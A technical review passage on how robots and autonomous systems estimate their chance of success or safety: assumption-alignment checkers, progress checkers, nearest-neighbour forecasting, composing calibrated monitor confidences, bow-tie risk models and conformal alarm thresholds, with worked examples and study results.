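Scores like these do not need an exact meaning, because the program bases its forecast on past runs scored by the same checkers. If a checker always gives 0.44 when one block is stuck, the program can learn what to forecast from that score. A checker causes problems, however, if it gives the same score in situations that require different forecasts.

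Another checker from the same paper shows how this can happen. It tests whether a human bystander is undoing the robot's work. Let H be the number of times the person has helped, by placing a block correctly or fixing a problem, and E the number of times the person has done the opposite. The score is 1 if E = 0, and 0.5 if E is above 0 but H = 0. Otherwise it is

((H − E) / H) / ((E + 10) / 10).

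Someone who has helped five times and hindered twice gets 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, the same value as someone who has only ever hindered, no matter how many times. The program cannot tell these two people apart using this checker alone.

Some assumptions are hard to check and designers will miss others, so Cao and colleagues added a second kind of program, the progress checker, which measures how the task is advancing, whatever the cause of any trouble. The maze robot has two, one that computes its average speed since the start and one that computes the share of the original distance to the charger that the robot has covered.

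### From checker scores to a probability

Checkers make occasional mistakes, so the program first smooths the alignment scores. If v(t) is a checker's latest result and f(t) the smoothed score, then

f(t) = λf(t − 1) + (1 − λ)v(t).

The researchers set λ to 0.3. A score of 1 falls to 0.3 after one result of 0 and to 0.09 after a second. If the first 0 was a mistake and the next two results are 1, the score rises back to 0.94. In the grid-maze study described below, values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference. The progress checkers need no smoothing because they already combine observations from the whole run.

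Next, the program computes how long the rest of the task should take if every assumption holds. For the maze robot, this planned remaining time R is 4 s for each straight segment of the path, to allow for turning, plus 1.2 times the path length divided by the robot's top speed. For a 400 m path with 8 segments and a top speed of 10 m/s, R is 32 + 48 = 80 s.

Violated assumptions usually make the rest of the task take longer than planned. The forecast of the total time is therefore

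time so far + R × η,

where η is a scaling coefficient. An η of 1 means that the rest will go as planned, and an η of 2 means that it will take twice as long.

The program computes η from past runs, in which the outcome is known. Suppose a past run took 140 s in total, and 50 s into it the planned remaining time was 60 s. The remainder took 90 s, so η at that moment was 90/60 = 1.5. The program stores η with all the checker scores from that moment. Each past run supplies many such samples.

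The 2022 version applied the multiplier to the whole predicted time, including the part that had already passed. With 200 s elapsed, 10 s remaining and a multiplier of 0.9, it would forecast a total of 189 s, less than the time already elapsed. Scaling only the remaining time avoids this.

To choose a coefficient for the current run, the program looks for the stored samples whose scores are most similar to the current ones. It measures the distance between two sets of scores by adding up the absolute differences, each multiplied by a weight. In the maze study, the weight was 1 for every alignment checker, 2 for average speed and 3 for the share of the distance covered. The researchers chose these values by judgement and did not try to optimise them. The program keeps the k nearest samples, with k = 15 in the 2022 study, and gives closer samples more influence. A sample at distance d gets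 a raw weight of

max(0, 5 − d) + 0.5,

and the program divides each raw weight by their sum so that the weights add up to 1.

In an invented case with only three neighbours, the robot has been driving for 60 s, the planned remaining time is 80 s, and the limit is 220 s.

| Past sample | Distance | Raw weight | Weight | η | Forecast (s) | Within 220 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60 + 80 × 1 = 140 | yes |
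| B | 2.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 60 + 80 × 1.5 = 180 | yes |
| C | 3.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 60 + 80 × 3 = 300 | no |

The probability of success is the total weight of the samples that predict on-time arrival, here 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The weighted average of the three forecasts is 184 s, half a minute before the deadline, so someone who looked only at the average would miss the one-in-five chance of failure.

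If the designers require a probability of at least 0.7, the program reports that the robot will succeed, but if they require at least 0.9, it reports that the robot will fail.

In this study, "success" means only that the robot arrives in time. A robot that bumps into an obstacle and arrives after 200 s still counts as a success. Designers who care about collisions have to include them in the definition of success, as Cao and colleagues did in their next study. The method also requires a performance measure that adds up over the run, such as time, and a task that ends.

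### Three studies

The researchers tested the method on the maze robot, on a robot in a simpler grid maze, and on a physical robot arm.

| | Navigation | Grid maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | simulated robot with an overhead camera | simulated robot that senses only nearby cells | Sawyer arm with a ceiling camera |
| Success | reach the charger within 60, 150, 300 or 220 s, depending on the maze | reach the goal within set numbers of moves and collisions | arrange nine blocks within 300 s |
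| Disturbances | camera noise or distortion, combined with drift or a changed speed | false assumptions about the maze and how the robot moves in it | changed camera hue, saturation, exposure or brightness |
| Training | 41 runs in each of Mazes 1 and 2 | at most one false assumption, 50 runs per configuration | 30 runs, 10 of them undisturbed |
| Test | 41 runs in each of Mazes 3 and 4 | two false assumptions, 50 runs per configuration | 30 runs, 10 of them undisturbed |

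The grid maze is a Markov chain, so the robot's next position depends only on its current position and its action. In the standard version, the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. It computes the best action for each cell from an assumed version of the maze, which may have the wrong walls, actions, probabilities or rewards. Its sensors give a false reading 1% of the time. One alignment checker compares the robot's actual movements with the assumed probabilities, and another compares the cells around it with the assumed map.

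The arm's planned remaining time is simpler to calculate. A misplaced block needs one move if its target position is free and two if another block is in the way, and each move takes about 9 s in normal conditions.

In the navigation study, the researchers first tested whether violations were related to performance. For each run, they compared the average number of violations detected per time step with the time the robot took to reach the charger. The correlation was 0.778 in Maze 1, 0.874 in Maze 2, 0.802 in Maze 3 and 0.890 in Maze 4, so a straight line through the data would account for about 61% to 79% of the variation in completion time. The simulator stopped any run that reached 400 s, so the slowest runs would otherwise have had longer times.

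The test was favourable because the researchers had written a checker for each property they disturbed: the camera's noise and distortion, and the robot's speed and steering. The correlations show that the checkers work and that these faults slow the robot down, but not how the method handles faults that nobody anticipated.

In all three studies, the forecasts also gave clearly lower probabilities of success from an early stage to runs that went on to fail, and discriminability was high by halfway through the allotted time. The navigation tests use new mazes with faults seen in training, and the arm's tests use new block layouts with camera problems seen in training. Only the grid maze tests deliberately go beyond the training data, by combining two false assumptions when the training runs had at most one. These results show discriminability but don't establish whether the forecasts are calibrated.

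The method can also discount a harmless violation. In one run with the arm, the room's lighting changed slightly after 20 s. The checkers for image brightness and the state of the table reported violations, but those for visible and missing blocks did not. The forecast remained favourable because the training data included similar cases. The arm finished in just under a minute.

### Why alignment checkers respond earlier

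Cao and colleagues also made forecasts with each kind of checker alone. Early in a run, the alignment checkers separated successes from failures better than the progress checkers did, especially in the navigation and robot-arm studies. Later, both kinds did well.

Two maze robots are starting their runs, one with a clear camera and one with a very noisy camera. Their progress scores are identical because neither has covered any distance, but their alignment scores already differ when the first image arrives. The noise will slow the second robot, and a progress checker can detect the slowdown only after it has happened.

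The advantage depends on what the robot can sense. The navigation robot and the arm have cameras that show the whole workspace, so their checkers can test many assumptions at once. The robot in the grid maze senses only its immediate surroundings. If its map is wrong about a wall ten cells away, no checker can detect the error until the robot gets near the wall, so high discriminability came later in that study.

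Progress checkers are also slow to react when conditions change during a run, because they average over the run so far. Suppose a robot drives at 5 m/s for 60 s and then stops. Its average speed is still 4.3 m/s ten seconds after stopping, and 2.5 m/s after a minute. An alignment checker for the assumption that the robot moves at the expected speed would return 0 as soon as the robot stopped, and its smoothed score would fall from 1 to 0.03 within three readings.

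### Sudden changes and failed forecasts

The researchers tested this in six more runs, changing the conditions partway through each. Each row of the table describes a single run, so it shows how the forecasts can behave, not how often they behave that way.

| Change | Alignment checkers only | Progress checkers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: camera becomes noisy after 60 s | forecast falls at once | falls slowly | falls at a speed in between |
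| Navigation: camera noise ends after 60 s | rises almost at once | rises slowly | rises almost at once, but less |
| Navigation: wheels develop a severe drift after 60 s | predicts success for a long time | the same | the same |
| Grid maze: new walls appear at move 15 | falls, recovers after move 18, reacts to collisions only at move 36 | predicts success until about move 28, then falls steeply | reacts to the walls and to the collisions |
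| Arm: camera colours and brightness change after 54 s | falls quickly | falls quickly | falls quickly |
| Arm: a person keeps moving blocks away for the first 60 s | predicts success | predicts failure after 30 to 40 s, slow to recover afterwards | predicts failure after 30 to 40 s, recovers sooner |

The run with the drifting wheels is the clearest failure. The wheel bias, which makes the robot drift to one side, ranged from −2 to 2 in the training runs. For this run, the researchers set it to −4.5, and the robot drove in circles whenever it was supposed to go straight. The checkers detected the violations, but the program kept forecasting that the robot would arrive in time. It had no record of a run with such severe drift, so it based its forecasts on runs with milder problems.

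The design of the method makes this kind of error likely. A checker that returns only true or false can give the same result for a robot that drifts a little and for one that drives in circles. The program also always uses the nearest samples, however distant. Beyond a distance of 5, the formula above gives every sample the same raw weight of 0.5. If all the nearest samples are that far away, the program takes a plain average of runs that hardly resemble the current one and reports it like any other probability. Cao and colleagues suggest that future versions test whether the current conditions lie within the robot's past experience.

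Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, use a fast statistical test to compare the robot's observations with its model's predictions and trigger a new assessment of the task when needed. Such a test can detect a mismatch even if the same fault has never been recorded before. The new assessment is still limited by the accuracy of the model it uses.

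In the run where a person kept moving the blocks, the alignment checkers detected no problem, although the arm could not have finished if the person had carried on. This was because the training data contained nothing similar and the checker for the assumption that nothing else moves did not work properly. The progress checkers still lowered the forecast because they detected that blocks were not reaching their places, which did not require identifying the cause.

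The person stopped interfering after 60 s, and the arm completed the task in less than another 100 s. This outcome matched the alignment checkers' prediction of success rather than the progress checkers' prediction of failure. But the method applies a single coefficient to all of the remaining time, so it effectively forecasts what will happen if present conditions continue. By that standard, the progress checkers were right while the person was interfering.

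In the grid maze, a checker detected the new walls one move after they appeared. At the same moment, the checker that tests whether the robot is approaching its goal stopped reporting a violation, so the total number of violations did not change. A monitor that only counted violations would have missed the new walls. The forecast fell because it depends on which assumptions are violated, then recovered because the robot kept getting closer to the goal.

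From move 29 on, the robot repeatedly hit a wall. One of the alignment checkers tested whether the collision sensor was accurate, but none tested the assumption that the robot does not run into walls. The forecast from the alignment checkers did not respond to the collisions until move 36. The forecast from a progress checker that counted collisions dropped much sooner.

The researchers knew in advance that some assumptions would go unchecked. They did not write a checker for the camera's position and direction in the navigation study, or for the calibration of the camera above the arm, because both were too difficult, and they had none for the output of the arm's planner. Suppose somebody knocks the ceiling camera so that the mapper places every block 5 cm from its true position. All nine blocks are still visible, their colours are right and nothing on the table is moving, so the checkers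 for these assumptions pass. The gripper then closes beside each block. The first sign of trouble would be the arm's failure to pick anything up. A progress checker that measures the time since the last completed move would detect this failure but would not identify the camera as the cause.

Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, consider such gaps unavoidable because the number of assumptions behind a sophisticated agent in a complex task can be "staggeringly large", and it is difficult to identify and validate them all. They propose complementing the checkers with an analysis of the model the agent uses to make decisions. Cao and colleagues agree that it may be impossible to identify every assumption, and rely on progress checkers to cover the missing ones.

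The experiments support using both kinds of checker. Progress checkers can respond to any cause of trouble, but only after it has affected the task. They are good enough for a robot that is late to its charger, but of little use for the cart on the wet floor, which progresses normally until it brakes for the obstacle.

### Choosing between behaviours

Besides warning a supervisor, a forecast can help a robot choose among several ways of doing a task. Pedersen and Crandall's algorithm AlegAATr makes this choice among behaviors called generators. Each generator has its own assumptions, its own checkers and an expected performance for when the assumptions hold. AlegAATr forecasts how well each generator will do by multiplying this expected performance by a coefficient learned from past runs, then selects the generator with the highest forecast.

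In one of their tests, the simulated robot with the nine blocks has six generators, which let it set up the table, flip blocks over, gather them, spread them out, ask a bystander to fix problems, or ask the bystander to do the whole job. When it asks for help, the robot assumes that the bystander hears and understands the request, is willing to help and knows what to do. It cannot verify these assumptions beforehand, so every checker starts at 1, as if its assumption were true.

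In a run with an unresponsive bystander, the robot spent the first 15 s asking the person to set up the table. When the person did not respond, the forecast for this generator fell, and the robot spent the next 20 s asking for help with specific problems. It then did the work itself and finished after just over 150 s. Testing the assumption therefore took about half a minute, much as test braking would add some time to the warehouse cart's trip down every aisle.

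Twelve people then controlled the same robot by choosing its generators with buttons, and they mostly had the robot do the work itself. With a simulated bystander who did everything the robot asked, AlegAATr was significantly faster than the participants (p < 0.001). The difference was not significant when the bystander only fixed problems or did not respond.

The assumptions can also concern another decision-maker. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version the researchers used, each player gets 60 points if both cooperate and 20 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets nothing. One of AlegAATr's generators cooperates and punishes a partner who defects. This strategy makes sense only if punishment leads the partner to cooperate, so a checker tracks whether it does. After each punishment,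 the checker halves its score, then adds 0.5 if the partner cooperates in the next round. Two failed punishments in a row reduce the score from 1 to 0.25.

When a partner who had always defected began to cooperate in round 11, the forecasts for the cooperative generators rose immediately. Across three games, AlegAATr earned significantly more than three other algorithms that choose between the same behaviours. Against 33 human players in a related game, it did significantly better than only one of the three algorithms. In a third test, it controlled one of four simulated predators that had to surround their prey, and it performed about as well as the three best existing strategies and better than four others.

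Some of these checkers work only while the robot uses the generator concerned. For example, the agent cannot learn whether a partner returns cooperation unless it cooperates. When it does something else, the score keeps its old value, which may no longer be correct. One version of AlegAATr therefore tends to judge a generator it has just used by the rewards earned, and one it has not used for some time by the forecast. If that forecast is good, the generator gets another trial.

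These experiments test how well the agent chooses generators, not whether its forecast probabilities are accurate. An agent can choose well with inaccurate forecasts as long as the best generator usually has the highest forecast.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The group's two most recent studies use the method in games and simulated markets, without physical robots. One of them, *Automated Feature Engineering for Contextual Bandits via AATention Transfer Learning* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2025), tries to replace the hand-written checkers with a small neural network trained to produce the checker scores. Hand-written checkers take longer to program than the behaviours they assess. The network takes written descriptions of the generator and the task, along with up to 300 numbers that describe the current situation, and outputs up to 100 scores between 0 and 1.

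The network learned from hand-written checkers in two games. The researchers then applied it to currency trading with ten years of historical prices, repeated two-player games, and a hunting game in which three players can cooperate to catch a stag or compete for a hare. They report that the transfer worked in several of these settings, but imperfectly. In a new setting, the agent still needs training runs to learn how the scores relate to success.

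The network saves work, but its scores are harder to interpret than hand-written checkers. An engineer can read a hand-written checker and see that it tests, for example, whether the camera image is recent. In a task without hand-written checkers, the network's scores have no specified meaning. If one of them falls, the forecast may change for good reasons, but the engineer does not learn which assumption has failed.

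In the other study, *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, Pedersen and Crandall (2026) tested whether checker scores contain anything that a neural network could not learn from the raw data. They trained the same kind of network on three sets of inputs: raw data such as each player's last action and payoff, checker scores, and both together. They also compared two training procedures. In the standard one, the agent mostly repeats what has worked and occasionally tries something at random. In the new one, it first acts entirely at random, then builds a model from the results and follows it.

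The researchers scored each agent with cooperative partners and with uncooperative ones, then took the lower score. An agent that scored 0.9 with uncooperative partners and 0.3 with cooperative ones would therefore get 0.3. Across three games, agents given checker scores appeared to adapt better than agents given raw data, but the training procedure made a larger difference. The researchers also gave some agents both checker scores and raw data, because checker designers may overlook important information that the raw data might still contain.

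## Combining several checks into one confidence estimate

Assumption-alignment tracking predicts success from similar past runs and doesn't use a proof, even if the engineers have one. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses monitors to estimate the probability that each assumption of such a proof holds, then combines the estimates with a formula into one probability that the system will stay safe.

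### Why a list of verdicts is not enough

Suppose six monitors watch an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, and one of them reports a violation. The operator needs to know whether that assumption matters at the moment. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a position paper, the same group lists six assumptions behind the vehicle's safety proof:

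1. The vehicle is in a state from which the verification succeeded.
2. It moves as the model predicts.
3. The obstacle detector's distance error is within a known bound.
4. So are the errors in the measured distance and heading to the pipeline.
5. The detector misses no obstacle.
6. The detector reports no obstacle that is not there.

If the detector currently reports an obstacle, assumption 5 is irrelevant. If it reports none, assumptions 3 and 6 are irrelevant. The guarantee therefore stands in either of two cases:

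- the detector reports no obstacle, and 1, 2, 4 and 5 hold;
- the detector reports an obstacle, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 hold.

The formula printed in the paper swaps assumptions 5 and 6, which contradicts the explanation next to it. A monitor built from this formula would ignore missed obstacles whenever the detector reported no obstacles.

Even with the right formula, yes-or-no verdicts discard information. The vehicle can only estimate its distance from an obstacle by sonar, so a monitor may have weak evidence either way. If two independent assumptions each have a 55% chance of holding, their monitors would both report "holds", although the chance that both assumptions hold is only about 30%. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly criticizes runtime monitoring in general for typically reporting "violated" or "not violated" without a confidence that engineers could propagate through a safety argument.

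The system has been proven safe whenever its assumptions hold, so the probability that they hold is a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe.

### Verify, calibrate, compose

The method has three steps. First, engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions. They divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes, use simulation to discard the clearly unsafe ones, and try to prove that the system is safe in each of the rest. The boxes where the proof succeeds form a sufficient assumption, under which verification guarantees safety. A single monitor usually can't check the whole assumption, so the engineers split it into parts that monitors can check, joined by "and", "or" and "not". For example, if either of two redundant sensors is enough, they join the two with "or".

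Second, they build a monitor for each part and calibrate it with Platt scaling, which passes the monitor's raw confidence through an S-shaped curve. They fit the curve's two parameters to records of what the monitor reported and whether the assumption held. A weight λ sets how heavily the fit penalises overconfidence. At 0.5, the fit penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, and at 0.8 it penalises overconfidence more.

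Third, a composition function turns the separate confidences into one.

To judge the result, the researchers measure how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. If M is the monitor's confidence in an assumption A, the expected calibration error is the average size of the gap:

ECE = E[ |P(A | M) − M| ].

The conservative calibration error, which the paper introduces, is the largest overstatement at any confidence level p:

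CCE = max over p of [ p − P(A | M = p) ].

In practice, analysts sort the predictions into bins, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the observed frequency. Here is an invented monitor that gives only two different values:

| Confidence | Moments | Assumption held | Frequency | Confidence minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

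The expected error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. The conservative error is 0.05 because it leaves out the second row, where the monitor's confidence was too low. If a monitor's conservative error is zero or less, its confidence is never too high.

### From assumptions to safety

The errors so far concern the assumptions. Two further conditions relate them to safety, which is what the operator wants to know about. An assumption is safety-relevant up to e₂ if at most a fraction e₂ of the model's behaviours that violate it are safe. The model is safety-relevant up to e₁ if at most a fraction e₁ of the real system's behaviours that the model cannot produce are safe.

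The method is more accurate when violations lead to unsafe outcomes, because it uses confidence in the assumptions as its estimate of safety. Every run that stays safe despite a violation makes that estimate too pessimistic.

The central theorem adds up the errors. If the combined monitor's expected calibration error for the assumptions is at most e₃, then its expected calibration error for safety is at most

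e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

If e₁, e₂ and e₃ were 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the limit would be 0.17. The limit holds because every run in which the assumptions hold is safe, so the probability of safety equals the probability that the assumptions hold plus the share of runs that are safe despite a violation. That share is at most e₁ + e₂, and the monitor's own error adds at most e₃.

A second theorem bounds only overconfidence and requires fewer conditions. If the combined monitor overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most e, it overstates the probability of safety by at most e, whatever the values of e₁ and e₂. This is because cases where the system stays safe despite violated assumptions only raise the true probability of safety. Engineers mainly concerned about missed alarms therefore need assumptions that are sufficient for safety and a monitor that does not overstate the probability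 that they hold. They can drop the two relevance conditions if they accept more false alarms.

### How to combine two confidences

Suppose a proof needs two assumptions, and their calibrated monitors report 0.9 and 0.8. Three simple rules give very different answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Equal-weight average | (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 | 0.85 |
| Squared product | (0.9 × 0.8)² | 0.52 |

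The product is correct if the two assumptions are independent. To see what happens otherwise, imagine 100 runs in which the first assumption fails 10 times and the second 20 times. If the failures never coincide, 30 runs have a violation, and both assumptions hold in 70. If all 10 failures of the first fall among the 20 failures of the second, both hold in 80. The true joint probability can therefore lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the general form of these limits, which are named after Fréchet and Hoeffding, and proves that nobody can narrow them without further information:

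max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both hold) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The average, 0.85, lies outside this range, so it can't be correct under any kind of dependence. The squared product lies below the range, and the researchers propose it only as a deliberately cautious rule.

The range for the combined probability is narrow enough to use with two assumptions, but it widens quickly as more are added. If four components each succeed with probability 0.75, the probability that all four succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.75. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* narrows the range by measuring how often components succeed together. In one comparison, this joint data raised the guaranteed minimum from 0.25, obtained with data on pairs only, to 0.41.

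Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. This is right when only one of the assumptions has to hold. If two redundant sensors work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, independence gives a 0.98 chance that at least one works, but if a common cause makes them fail together, the chance is only 0.9. When both assumptions have to hold, a common cause raises the joint probability from 0.72, the product of the two probabilities, towards 0.8, so the product is conservative. The product overestimates the joint probability when the violations tend to occur at different times.

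The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lets evaluators assume that safeguards fail independently only if they have evidence for it. If two safeguards fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, the probability that both fail is 0.02 if they are independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The warehouse cart's brakes and accelerometer are each faulty on one trip in 100. Both could be faulty on as many as one trip in 100, rather than the one in 10,000 that independence would give.

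Engineers can sometimes foresee that several assumptions will fail together. If murky water blurs the underwater vehicle's sonar image, the detector may miss obstacles, report false ones and misjudge distances at once. The position paper therefore recommends one joint probability model for all the assumptions about a component, and separate monitors only for different components.

### Tests on a car and an underwater vehicle

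The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems, each with a neural network controller and two assumptions that both had to hold.

The first is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must drive up one hill to gather speed for the other. A run counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. One assumption is that the car's starting position and sensor errors lie in the region where verification succeeded. Its monitor starts with many guesses about these values, gives more weight to those that fit the readings, and computes the share of the weight on guesses that satisfy the assumption. The other assumption is that the car behaves as the model predicts, including that the hill has the gentler of two possible slopes. Its monitor tests whether the last six readings fit the model.

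The second system is an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 m and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Its monitors are similar to the first system's. In a third of the runs, on average, a fin gets stuck and limits how sharply the vehicle can turn.

The researchers recorded 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle. They calibrated the monitors on a random half of the data and tested them on the other half, 20 times. Besides the rules above, they tried two that learn from joint records of both monitors. Logistic regression fits a weight for each monitor, and the Bayesian rule updates its confidence at every step according to how typical the two readings are of runs where the assumptions hold. The average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. These are the results for predicting safety, with λ at 0.5:

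| Estimate | Car: discriminability | Car: expected calibration error | Vehicle: discriminability | Vehicle: expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.807 | 0.188 |
| Squared product | 0.784 | 0.213 | 0.821 | 0.239 |
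| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian rule | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.917 | 0.140 |

For the car, the product is clearly better than either monitor alone, which makes sense because each monitor cannot detect one of the two causes of failure. For the vehicle, the product is only slightly better than the first monitor. Squaring the product changes its calibration but not its discriminability.

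Averaging was poorly calibrated, as expected. If one monitor's confidence in its assumption is close to 0 and the other's is close to 1, the average is about 0.5, even though the proof almost certainly does not apply. At its worst confidence level, the average overstated safety by 0.47 for the car and 0.42 for the vehicle, compared with 0.18 for the product in both cases.

The Bayesian rule had by far the best discriminability for the vehicle. It had the worst calibration for the car, where it was less accurate than either monitor alone. One possible reason is that the rule treats each step as independent evidence, even though the car's second monitor reuses five of its six readings from one step to the next.

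The ranking also depends on calibration. When the researchers raised λ to 0.8, the average's calibration error fell to 0.172 for the car and 0.120 for the vehicle, while the product's rose to 0.223 and 0.310. The stronger penalty lowered the separate confidences, which corrected the average's overestimate but made the product too low.

It did not reliably prevent overconfidence either. The product's largest overstatement for the car hardly changed, because the second monitor became less conservative in the cases where it was at least 90% confident. The researchers suggest using such estimates as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

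### Does the model explain most safe behaviour?

The theorem's limit is useful only if violated assumptions usually lead to failure, as they did in the experiments. When an assumption was violated, only 18% of the car's runs and 6% of the vehicle's were safe. For the car, substituting 0.18 for e₁ + e₂ and 0.087, the product's error on the assumptions, for e₃ gives a limit of about 0.27, compared with a measured error of 0.129.

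Other systems may be less favourable. A model that covers more of the real system's behaviour is harder to verify, so engineers often settle for a simple model with strict assumptions. If they could prove the car safe only for perfect sensors, every real run would violate that assumption and trigger the monitor's alarm. The researchers began with simple models they could verify and extended them step by step.

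Engineers can check part of this premise during operation. The alignment monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, which compares a model's predictions with what the system does, can often identify the better of two models after a few hundred observations. But it requires observations of the system's full state, and its score covers only past behavior.

The error limits for the composition rules apply only when two assumptions are combined, and they require those assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. The researchers report that this independence held approximately in their experiments.

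### Risk diagrams

Some systems have no proof to start from. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) starts instead from a hazard analysis, which engineers draw as a bow-tie diagram. The diagram shows threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the paths between them.

For the simulated car, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in its path. The first barrier is the camera-based driving network, which should slow the car down in time. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and the second barrier, radar-based emergency braking, should prevent the collision. The program multiplies the rate of each threat by the probability that each barrier fails.

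Suppose three threats occur per minute, the network fails to handle 10% of them, and emergency braking fails in 20% of those cases. The expected rate is 3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.06 collisions per minute, which means a 6% chance of at least one collision in the next minute. If a blurred camera raises the network's failure rate to 50%, the expected rate rises to 0.3 collisions per minute and the chance to 26%.

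The team estimated how conditions affect each barrier by simulating scenes with only one kind of threat. They ran 300 scenes to assess how well the network handles other vehicles. The network's chance of success depends on seven monitor outputs: a blur detector and an occlusion detector for each of three cameras, and a detector for unfamiliar images. To avoid testing every combination, the team estimated the effect of each output separately and multiplied the results. This assumes that the outputs are independent of each other once it is known whether the barrier succeeds.

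Over 608 validation runs, the estimates fitted the collisions better than a constant rate of 0.829 per minute, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. The comparison gave the constant rate an advantage, because the team computed that rate afterwards from the same runs. Above one collision per minute, the estimates tended to be too high. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it relies on increased the time for each driving decision from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds.

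Hartsell and colleagues need a list of threats and barriers and enough simulated failures to measure them. Ruchkin and colleagues don't need such a list, but they do need a model they can verify. Both methods rely on independence. In a bow-tie diagram, the barriers must not share a cause of failure that the program leaves out. For instance, heavy rain weakens both cameras and radar, so each barrier's estimate has to account for rain.

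### Checking the forecast itself

Engineers can also leave the first forecast as it is and train a second program to judge it. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, did this for assumption-alignment tracking. The first program predicts success or failure, and the second estimates the probability that this prediction is right. It uses four facts:

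- how far the current checker scores are from the nearest stored samples;
- how confident the first prediction is;
- what share of the predicted total time has passed;
- what share of the task the robot has completed.

The distance addresses a weakness of the original method, which uses the nearest past runs even when they are very different from the current one. The second program is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

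The study also measured the calibration of the original forecasts, which turned out to be poor for the robot arm:

| Method | Maze: discriminability | Maze: expected calibration error | Arm: discriminability | Arm: expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Original forecast with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Original forecast with Platt scaling | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
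| Second-level assessment | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Platt scaling corrected the probabilities about as well as the second-level assessment and is much simpler, but it could not improve discriminability because it keeps the runs in almost the same order. In the last row, discriminability measures how well the second program separates right predictions from wrong ones, while in the other rows it measures how well a forecast separates successful runs from failures. The last row's 0.948 therefore does not show that the arm became better at predicting its own success.

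No single fact was enough, and the distance alone gave a discriminability of 0.606 in the maze and 0.634 for the arm. Like the original method, the second program needs a performance measure that adds up over the run. It also needs extra data and a way to tell how much of the task is complete. The training and test data came from the same set of operating conditions, so the study does not test whether the second program would have caught the earlier failure with the severely drifting wheels.

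Recalibration also helps programs that predict safety directly from camera images. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) found that such predictors were overconfident and that calibration consistently reduced their error, even for predictions far into the future.

### When conditions differ from the calibration data

All these corrections assume that operating conditions resemble those in the calibration data. Suppose a monitor gives a reassuring reading in 80% of the moments when an assumption holds and in 20% of those when it is violated. If violations make up a third of all moments in the calibration data, a reassuring reading means an 89% chance that the assumption holds. If they make up two thirds of moments in operation, the same reading means only a 67% chance, but the monitor will still report 89%, even though its error rates have not changed.

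Conformal prediction, a popular way to set alarm thresholds with a guarantee, makes this condition precise. It requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among all the scores. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest of N past scores is therefore at least k/(N + 1).

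In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to warn test pilots a quarter of a second before the sideways acceleration becomes excessive. They simulated aircraft with varying characteristics until they had 50 unsafe flights. Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state and computes a score that is low if the state resembles those just before a failure. To miss at most 10% of failures, it sounds the alarm at any score up to the 46th smallest from the 50 unsafe flights, because 46/51 is just over 0.9. In tests on 500 simulated flights, the miss rate stayed within the chosen limit.

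The guarantee requires the real aircraft to behave like another random draw from the simulated ones. Failures can become more or less frequent without affecting the guarantee, because the threshold depends only on unsafe flights, but they must look the same as they did in simulation.

Robot data often break this condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that successive readings from a robot depend on each other, and that wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings shift the data, so the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. The betting monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues avoids the first problem, because its limit on false alarms holds even if successive readings depend on each other.

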